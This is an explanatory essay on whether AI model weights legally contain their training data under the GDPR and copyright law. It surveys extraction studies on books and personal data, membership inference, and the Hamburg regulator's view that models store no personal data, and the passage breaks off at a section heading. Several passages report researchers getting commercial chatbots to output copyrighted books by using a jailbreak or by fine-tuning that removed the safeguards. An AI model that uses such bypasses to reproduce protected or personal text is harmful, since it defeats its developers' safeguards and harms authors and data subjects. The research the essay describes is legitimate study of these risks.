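# Whether trained AI models legally contain their training data, and what this means for orders to remove capabilities

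## Model weights, training data and the legal question

A trained AI model is a computer file that consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers produce them by running a training program over a very large collection of text, images or other material. Much of that material has living authors, and much of it describes real people. Regulators, courts and scholars disagree about whether the finished file still contains the material in a legal sense. The disagreement matters because authorities can order a company to erase data or destroy copies that it holds unlawfully, and such an order covers the model only if there is a legal basis for applying it to the weights.

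### From text to weights

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands, and replaces each one with a number. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, gives an example using OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-3. The German sentence "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" (loosely, "Does an LLM store personal data?") becomes twelve tokens. The word "personenbezogen" accounts for five of them: "person", "en", "be", "z" and "ogen". The token "ogen", number 6644, also appears at the end of *gelogen*, the German for "lied". Most tokens are fragments like this that occur in many unrelated sentences.

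The model itself is a mathematical function. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, write it in their essay *The Files are in the Computer* as f_θ: V^j → P(V), where V is the vocabulary and θ stands for the weights. The function takes a sequence of j tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability.

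The training program sets the weights by feeding the function a stretch of real text, comparing its probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows, and shifting the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The developer then stops the process and saves θ without attaching the training text.

To generate text, a second procedure uses the probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so their answers vary. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that this variation comes from the procedure that picks tokens. The weights don't change until somebody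 trains the model further.

An engineer can point to the particular ones and zeros that make up an ordinary document on a disk. This is generally impossible with a model's weights, because each passage of training text changes many weights and each weight reflects many passages. Lemley and Cooper add that the people who build models typically do not know precisely what a model has retained, or where, so AI companies are not hiding this information.

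The model file is also too small to hold all the training data. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, said in 2022 that it had squeezed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, less than a single colour pixel normally takes up. But this is an average, and training can preserve a few images nearly whole while leaving almost no trace of most. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the comparison but add that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

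### The model and the system around it

People who use a chatbot interact with the weights only through a larger system, of which the model is one component. According to the Hamburg DPA, the system usually takes the user's prompt, may add material from a database or an internet search, and then passes the result to the model. Filters typically process the raw output before the user sees it.

This makes it harder to infer what a model's weights contain from what a chatbot displays. A correct answer about a private person may come from a web page the system has just fetched, in which case it is not evidence of what the weights contain. A refusal is no better as evidence, since a filter may have blocked text that the model did produce. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as a rough parallel. Google stores complete scans but shows searchers only snippets, and it permanently withholds one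 snippet on each page and one whole page in ten, though the withheld pages remain in its database. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without the developer's filters and run the model however they like.

### What it means for a model to have memorised something

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging among other things that OpenAI's GPT models had "memorized" its articles. Given the beginning of an article, GPT-4 had continued with hundreds of words that differed from the original in only a few places. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and not typical use of its products. Cooper and Grimmelmann thought that the two sides, and the scholars commenting on them, were talking past one another, and proposed definitions to resolve the confusion.

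On their account, a model has memorised a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. *Reconstruction* means getting the copy out by any means, including methods of reading the weights that nobody has yet invented. *Regurgitation* means the model generates such a copy in response to a prompt, whatever the user wanted. If the user was trying to obtain the copy, this is also *extraction*.

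Memorisation is therefore a state of the file that arises during training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody runs the model. Either event proves memorisation, because the prompt did not supply the copied text, so it must have come from the model. Failing to extract a passage does not prove that the model hasn't memorised it, since the researcher may have used too short a prompt or made too few attempts. Published estimates of how much models memorise differ widely with the model and the method.

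Two images illustrate the difference between memorisation and generalisation. Researchers at Google DeepMind typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got back a grainy, slightly shifted copy of a photograph of her from the training set. Many other portraits would have suited that prompt, so the photograph must have been encoded in the weights. Another user had OpenAI's DALL·E 3 draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, England. The character is recognisable and might well raise a copyright problem, but no such picture existed in the training data. The model had combined what it encoded about Darth Vader and about bicycle accidents. Researchers call this generalisation, which falls outside the definition of memorisation.

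The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times*'s reasoning by suggesting that it would also justify suing a toothpick company. If you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length to binary and then to English, he argued, you can find today's front page in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with an imaginary model that repeats its prompt. It can produce any article ever written, but only if the user types in the article first. Likewise, all the information in the toothpick example lies in the instructions for measuring the toothpick. GPT-4, however, continued with text from the *Times* that was not in the prompt. I think this answers Cowen's objection, at least where the continuation is long.

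Adi Haviv and colleagues raise a more technical objection. They liken extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, where the scan holds some information but a recognisable picture appears only after a separate program infers one. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate program, because the model itself generates the sequence. Their reply is convincing for a page of a novel, but less so for a short fact, such as a birthday or a home town, which a model might guess correctly by chance.

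The definition also fits short facts poorly, because it requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of one training item. If a thousand web pages mention a politician's date of birth, a model may give the date reliably without having memorised any of the pages. This hardly matters for copyright, but it matters a good deal for data protection, because the date is information about a person however the model came to produce it.

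### Data protection and copyright

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) governs what organisations may do with information about people. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" and calls that person the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. Almost anything a controller does with personal data counts as "processing", and the regulation expressly lists storage as an example. Processing needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not override. Under Article 17, people can, with exceptions, require a controller to erase their data. The regulation does not apply to truly anonymous information.

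Supervisory authorities enforce these rules. Each EU country has at least one, and in Germany the individual states, including Hamburg, have their own. They investigate complaints, impose fines and can order a controller to erase data even if no data subject has asked. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national authorities together, mainly to keep their application of the GDPR consistent. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked it for an opinion on AI models, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) observes that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form no human can read. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to assess case by case whether a model holds personal data. The Hamburg DPA had concluded five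 months before the opinion that language models store no personal data.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts. Its basic prohibition is on reproduction, which means copying all or part of a work without permission. In United States law, a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, either directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with the film *Barbie*. A Blu-ray disc of the film is a copy, and so is a solid-state drive that holds it at lower resolution in another file format, because one can get enough of the film back out of either. On that functional reading, they conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised.

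Not everyone agrees with them. Cooper, who also co-wrote the earlier essay, and Lemley now expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work takes relatively little effort. In November 2025, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models, a ruling now under appeal. An English court found that same month that Stable Diffusion contained no copy of Getty's photographs.

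The answer for the same weights can therefore differ between data protection law and copyright law. A model that reliably gives a private person's address may contain personal data without containing a copy of any protected work. A model that can recite a recent novel about invented characters may contain a copy of the novel but no personal data from it except the author's name.

### What depends on the answer

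If the weights contain personal data, storing them counts as processing under the GDPR. The regulation therefore applies to a company that only keeps the file on a server, and to anyone within the regulation's scope who downloads it. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

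Copyright law leads to a similar result. If a model contains a copy of a work, Lemley and Cooper explain, then creating the model infringes unless some defence applies, even if no user ever asks for the work. Each download of the weights makes another copy, so developers who publish their weights face more legal exposure than those who keep them on their own machines. Lemley and Cooper consider this poor policy but a correct reading of the law. American courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work.

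If the weights do not contain training data, the Hamburg DPA's view is that people can demand access to, or erasure of, an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not the contents of the model itself. On this view, a business may also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The EDPB accepts a similar consequence for a model that is in fact anonymous, but warns that the developer's claim of anonymity is not sufficient proof. Even if the weights contain no copy of a work, the copyright owner can still sue over copies the developer made to train the model, or over infringing outputs.

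Whether a model contains its training data does not always decide the legal outcome. An authority keeps its powers over unlawful training even if the developer later makes the model anonymous, and the EDPB lists erasure of the model among the possible remedies. A regulator might therefore order erasure because of how the developer trained the model, whatever the model contains. Finding a copy of a work in the weights does not settle a copyright case either. The work may be out of copyright, the developer may have a licence, or an American court may accept that the copying was fair use. Two judges of the federal district court for Northern California applied that exception to the training of language models in 2025.

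### Removing data and removing a capability

The discussion so far concerns things that existed before training began, such as a photograph, a set of lyrics or a person's address. Legislators and regulators may also want a developer to remove a capability, meaning something the model can reliably do, such as giving competent help with synthesizing a poison. Removing a capability is a different kind of task from removing existing material, not just a larger one.

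*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why removing training data may not remove a capability. A developer can take a scientific paper out of the training set and, at great expense, train a new model whose weights the paper has not influenced. But the ability to explain how to synthesize a toxic molecule is not an item in any dataset. It may draw on thousands of chemistry texts, most of them harmless and lawfully obtained, and the model may combine them in ways that none of their authors did. Similarly, removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman does not guarantee that a model will be unable to draw him.

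The two kinds of order also differ in how compliance can be checked. An order to remove a song can name the song, and an expert can test the result by trying to extract the lyrics, although failing to extract them doesn't prove they are gone. An order to remove a capability has no original to compare the model's output with, so someone must first decide which tasks count, how badly the model must perform at them, and what tools and further training the tester may use.

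## How much training data can be recovered from weights

Most of the evidence about what weights contain comes from extraction, in which a researcher gives a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues with the rest. In recent experiments, researchers did not recover most passages this way, but they did recover a few whole books almost word for word and some real email addresses. The recovery rate depends on the model, how often the item appeared in the training data, and the length of the prompt.

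### Extraction as a probability

Because chatbots pick tokens with some randomness, it makes more sense to ask how likely a passage is than whether the model can ever produce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, split each passage into a prefix, which goes into the prompt, and a suffix. They then calculate the probability that the model continues with exactly that suffix. Since the model generates one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's k tokens:

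p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. If someone sends the same prompt n times, the chance of getting at least one exact copy is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token suffix, or about 38 English words, a probability of 0.98. The probability p of generating the whole suffix in one try is then 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and two tries give a better-than-even chance of recovering it. At 0.90 per token, p falls to about 0.005, and an even chance takes about 135 tries. Length matters just as much, since a 100-token suffix at 0.90 per token would need about 26,000 tries for an even chance.

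Anyone who holds the weights can calculate p, the probability that the model completes a prompt with a given suffix, in a single pass and without generating any text. Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or roughly one success in a thousand prompts. This threshold is stricter than it looks because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and the next word in ordinary prose is usually much less predictable.

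The researchers tested the threshold on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the Llama models. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to meeting it. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around one in ten quadrillion, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

The formula counts only exact copies produced by picking tokens at random, so it can overstate the effort needed to extract a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports substantially more memorisation when near-exact copies also count. With a different rule for choosing tokens, a passage near the 0.1% threshold often comes out almost word for word on the first try.

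### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied this measure to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included works by authors who were suing Meta, some very popular titles and some obscure ones. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, using the first half as the prompt and the second half as the target suffix. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix.

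Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, memorised more than any other model in the study, but only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3 could be extracted from it. Its coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984*.

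The differences hold at much stricter thresholds, as the table shows. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | Coverage at p ≥ 10% | Coverage at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
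| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Memorisation depends on more than model size. The two Llama models are about equally large and come from the same company, but the newer one memorised far more of *Harry Potter*. Among similarly sized models from different companies, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, though Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3.

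Longer prompts can also increase the amount of text extracted. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For several books, however, coverage levelled off well short of the whole text as prompts got longer.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody obtains a novel by typing in half of it to get the other half, so they also tried to generate a whole book. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter* and adding only the chapter headings, they got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim,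 common among defendants, that models hold only statistical correlations.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Extraction from commercial systems goes back to at least 2023, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 to output verbatim training text. The longest string was slightly over 4,000 characters. Developers now train their chatbots to refuse such requests and also filter their output, so results from open-weight models do not necessarily apply to commercial systems.

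*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Because their users cannot normally see token probabilities, the researchers compared the generated text with the original book. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, and reported the total as a share of the book.

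The best run on each model recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request to continue the text, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Generating the book cost about $120 with Claude and $2.44 with Gemini.

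Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two out-of-copyright books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text; the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. The experiments recovered nothing from a July 2025 novel that was too recent for any of the four models to have trained on.

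These figures do not rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one and mostly reported the single best run. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the first chapter, and starting from later chapters could recover other memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues recovered up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They first bypassed the developers' protections with further training that did not include those books.

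### Why a model cannot hold everything

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about those particular strings. The researchers measured that information as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the strings.

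As the training set grew, the total amount of information the models memorized rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight at twice the precision raised the average only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers put the training set at around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Their estimate looks low, because a token of English averages about four characters, so 15 trillion tokens would take up about 60 terabytes as plain text. Spread evenly, the model's capacity comes to 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot contain more than a small fraction of its training data.

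But even a small fraction of 15 trillion tokens is a lot of text. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or 0.27 megabytes as plain text. The same 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 13,000 books of that length without compression, if the model stored nothing else. The calculation supports developers, such as the music company Suno, that argue their models are too small to contain their training sets, but it has no bearing on whether a model contains a particular song.

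The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is rough, because it comes from models with at most 20 million parameters and a working model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and general patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares published estimates and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 in a different set-up, where models memorised random labels. Even at 0.8 bits, an 8-billion-parameter model would have room for nearly 3,000 books the length of *Gatsby*.

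More of this capacity goes to text that appears many times in the training data, because each appearance adjusts the weights again. A famous novel appears across the web in full copies, excerpts and quotations. For example, the seven largest models Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same passages from *Beloved*, and these were famous quotations with many copies online.

Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it nearly matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. They conclude that the remaining successes came from generalisation, meaning the models could predict those passages without having memorised them. This is compatible with the book results, because a typical passage that appears once in a huge training set leaves little behind, while the text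 of *Harry Potter* appears repeatedly.

### Names, contact details and biographical facts

Contact details follow regular formats, so they are easier to guess than a passage from a novel. Recent studies disagree about how much models have actually memorised.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, a public training dataset. They estimate that the whole dataset contains about 12.6 million email addresses. They gave the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers. A version with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7% of the items.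 The sample is small, and the phone results are based on only a few phone numbers.

Luo, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) that tests like this mostly measure guessing. If a prompt contains a person's full name, a model can often construct the right email address from a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt. With 100 tokens of preceding text, the largest model completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. On average, 90% of a correctly completed email address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% when completion failed.

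For prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. The models also did about as well on addresses they had never seen in training, which is strong evidence of guessing.

This criticism probably applies to some of the email addresses that Subramani and colleagues recovered, since they did not control for overlap. It applies less well to the IP addresses, because nobody can derive an IP address from a person's name, although a similar address earlier in the text could help. The two groups also used different models with different training data, so both sets of results may be right.

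A third experiment used no hints. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, 5,000 prompts that contained no names or addresses. On average, the replies included 374 distinct email addresses from the published emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which were part of the model's training data. The addresses were checked against the training data, but the model could still have guessed some of them, because many Enron addresses combine a first and last name in the usual way. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on their own models and found that fewer than 1% of the generated addresses and phone numbers were real. Many of the email addresses were generic ones beginning with "info" or "service".

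The clearest evidence on what drives memorisation comes from a controlled experiment in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted synthetic biographies, with details such as names, birthdays, universities and email addresses, into the training data between zero and 256 times. They chose the number of repetitions at random to measure the effect of repetition separately from that of the text itself.

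A model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens reached almost perfect accuracy with 16 repetitions when the prompt supplied most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Results for some details, such as occupations and email addresses, differed from results for others, and a model could memorise one fact from a biography but not the next.

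Larger models memorised the biographies after fewer repetitions. The same number of repetitions led to less memorisation in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Models that saw the biographies only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, whereas models that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than usual.

Deduplication, which means removing repeated documents before training, should therefore reduce the memorisation of personal data, but it doesn't remove facts repeated in different words. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many differently worded versions of each biography, the models still gave the personal details. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on these versions answered name-only prompts better than the model trained on identical copies. If a person's details appear on many different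 web pages, they may remain in the weights even if the developer removed every duplicate page.

On this evidence, the risk that a model will reproduce a private individual's contact details is low if that person appears once in a large training set and much higher if they appear dozens of times. *Hubble*'s models were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in some commercial training sets, so its repetition counts do not apply directly to models trained on those sets. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous relies on extraction research of this kind.

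### Results that do not prove storage

A model's output can resemble a training document even if the model hasn't memorized it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters and much of the right plot, but no block of 100 matching words. They scored this as zero extraction. A model could learn the characters and plot from reviews and summaries.

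Even an exact match does not identify the document from which the model learned the text. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted several passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. The passages were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had memorised them, almost certainly from other sources.

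A model can also infer something about a person that no training document states. For example, it might correctly name someone's home town from messages a user pastes into the prompt. The clues are then in the prompt, and the model supplies only general knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested whether models also make such inferences from text they have memorised. They trained models on invented chat logs and then asked which of ten personality descriptions fitted a given username. The models had memorised the chats but chose little better than at random. When asked instead which of ten usernames fitted a given description, they were right at most 34% of the time, for chats that had appeared 64 times in training.

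Membership inference tries to determine whether an item was in a model's training set. The standard method infers that a text was in the set if the model predicts it unusually well. Researchers often score these methods by how often they rank a training item above an item that was not in the training set, so 0.5 is chance. On the largest *Hubble* model, the best method scored 0.57 for biographies that appeared once in the training data, 0.69 for those that appeared four times, 0.90 for sixteen times and 1.0 for 64 times. Luo and colleagues tested eight methods on texts containing email addresses and got scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

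The size of modern training sets explains much of this weakness. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the success of membership inference from a model's capacity and the size of its training set. According to the formula, membership inference does no better than chance on the average item once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model in the capacity calculation was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

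To use membership inference in court, a claimant has to show how rarely it wrongly flags a model that was not trained on the claimant's data, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Measuring that rate requires such a model, but outsiders don't know the full training set and can't afford to retrain a large model without the disputed item. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend planting unique strings or watermarks in data before publishing it, or extracting the data from the model. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution for data already online. It uses identifiers that occur naturally in web text to build a comparison set after training, so it works only for data that contains them.

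Even a reliable membership test would not show whether a model's weights store a document. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could identify training items with a score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, but could not extract any of them. A claimant could in principle prove that a developer used a document without showing that anyone can recover it from the weights.

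## The argument that a language model stores no personal data

The Hamburg DPA published its paper in July 2024 to stimulate debate and to help companies and public bodies that wanted to use language models. It accepts that models sometimes reproduce text about real people, but denies that this makes the weights personal data. Its three theses are:

1. Storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model stores no personal data. A system built around the model must still comply with the GDPR whenever it processes personal data, particularly in its output.
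2. People's rights under the GDPR cannot relate to the model itself. They can relate to what goes into the system and what comes out of it.
3. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must follow the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model in a system.

The paper applies these theses to a person who types their own name into a company's chatbot and gets false information back. That person can ask the company to correct or, in some cases, erase the answer, but the GDPR's accuracy principle does not apply to the model. The weights do not change, so the chatbot may repeat the false statement unless the company adds a filter.

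Two separate arguments support the theses. The main one is that weights contain no information relating to any individual, so it doesn't matter how easily someone can extract text from them. The fallback is that extracting text takes so much effort, or is so legally doubtful, that the law should disregard it.

### Fragments and the relations between them

The main argument begins with tokens, the fragments into which a tokeniser splits text. The sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments is about Mia Müller. "Gel" can also begin *gelb* (yellow), and "Mü" can begin *Mühe* (effort). During training, the model learns how the fragments relate to one another in different contexts. The Hamburg DPA argues that if "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, this is a pattern of the German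 language and contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller. In its view, training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations and loses the references to specific people.

The point about fragments is weak because it applies to every digital file. A plain text file stores "Mia" as the numbers 77, 105 and 97, and 105 also stands for every other lower-case "i" in the file. The information about her lies in the order of the numbers. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) make the legal version of this objection in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. They argue that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, and that a JPEG, MP3 or PDF file can be personal data even though nobody can read it without software.

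Probabilities can contain information about a person, so it is not enough to reply, in the paper's defence, that a model holds only probabilities whereas a text file fixes the order of its characters. The "Mü" and "ller" example makes those probabilities look less specific than they are, because it considers only two neighbouring fragments. The probability of "ller" after "Mü" is a fact about German, but a model takes account of everything that precedes the next token. If it assigns a high probability to one particular street and house number after "Mia Müller, the dentist from Altona, lives at", that is information about her. Whether a given model does this has to be tested and cannot be determined from the way it splits up words.

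Kammeradvokaten's *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo from the Danish state's legal adviser, applies Hamburg's technical explanation to the Danish politician Lars Løkke Rasmussen, splitting his middle name into "L", "øk" and "ke". The memo says the model stores only these fragments, not his name as a piece of text. Yet the sample output in the same passage gives his date of birth, 15 May 1964.

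The paper also equates a model's learned knowledge with its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The embedding table is only the first part of the model, and most of a large model's weights are in the layers after it. Nolte and colleagues used MEMIT, an existing editing method, to change weights inside GPT-J-6B. Before the edit, the model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterwards it answered "Macron", while its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same.

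This counts against the Hamburg paper's claim that nobody can adjust particular parameters without putting the whole model at risk. As evidence, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic altered a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then talked about nothing else. The GPT-J edit was much narrower, but it was incomplete, since the model still answered "Trump" to a differently worded question. The weights evidently hold information about a named person, but not in one place where an engineer could simply delete it.

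To avoid exposing anyone, Nolte and colleagues chose a fact that everybody knows, so their experiment provides little evidence about private individuals. Wei and colleagues' models learned to recall invented biographies, which is better evidence on that point because the models could not have derived the details from general patterns of language.

### Statistical relations and storage

Industry groups still defend Hamburg's description of how models work. Bitkom's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission from the German digital industry association, defines storage as recording data so that it can be retrieved in its original format. It says that models learn statistical relations between data and encode them in their weights. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026)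 similarly describes weights as encoding probability distributions over sequences of tokens, with no separate entries like those in a database.

This is accurate as a description of the file. But a probability distribution can assign nearly all the probability to a single sequence, which is how Llama 3.1 70B produced a whole *Harry Potter* novel from the novel's first few words. Read strictly, Bitkom's definition would also mean that a JPEG does not store the photograph, because a JPEG normally permanently discards part of the original picture.

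Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), two officials of Germany's federal data protection authority, gave much the same description in their conference talk *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* but reached a different conclusion. They said that a large language model contains the link to a person in abstract form, not word for word, and that nobody can see this link by inspecting the model. They concluded that people can still extract personal data from such models. The two authorities therefore disagree less about the engineering than about whether abstract information counts as personal data.

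In *Do LLMs 'store' personal data?*, the privacy lawyers Moerel and Storm (2024) discuss the merits of the no-storage position and call their title question the wrong one to ask. Storage may well be the wrong word to argue over, because the GDPR's examples of processing also include retrieval, use and disclosure, and its definition of personal data does not mention storage. A company that runs a model to answer a question about a person is using whatever the weights contain about that person, whether or not the weights "store" it.

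### What the EU's highest court has counted as personal data

The Hamburg paper then turns to case law. The Court of Justice of the European Union has treated all of the following as personal data or as containing it: IP addresses, exam answers, officials' legal memos, vehicle identification numbers, and a code that records which advertising uses a website visitor has agreed to. According to the Hamburg DPA, these all serve as placeholders for a specific person, or for that person's characteristics or belongings, a function it calls "targeted association". Tokens and embeddings have no such function, so the paper concludes that they do not "relate" to anyone in the sense of the GDPR.

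The paper compares a complete vehicle identification number with a single fragment of a name, but the number's characters also mean nothing individually. A like-for-like comparison would use the longest run of text about a person that the model can reliably generate.

Some of the examples, such as exam answers and legal memos, are ordinary prose rather than placeholders. The Hamburg paper itself explains that the memos described applicants' nationality, marital status and employment, so they related to those people through their content. In each case the Court found a link to a person because one existed, which does not show that the link must be purpose-built. Nolte and colleagues cite the 2017 judgment on exam answers in support of a broad reading, because the Court said there that personal data potentially covers all kinds of information, including opinions. The Hamburg paper acknowledges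 that the Court has never ruled on language models.

The paper is right that the concept of personal data needs limits. If every number that someone's data had influenced were personal data, a country's average income would be the personal data of each of its taxpayers. Nolte and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that even weights linked to frequent phrases might be personal data. The paper's example of a name split into "Mü" and "ller" is a good answer to that suggestion. Under their main test, which is narrower and easier to defend, a model is personal data if someone can extract data from it in a way that makes identifying a person reasonably likely. Two models of identical design can therefore differ in whether they are personal data.

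### The comparison with encryption

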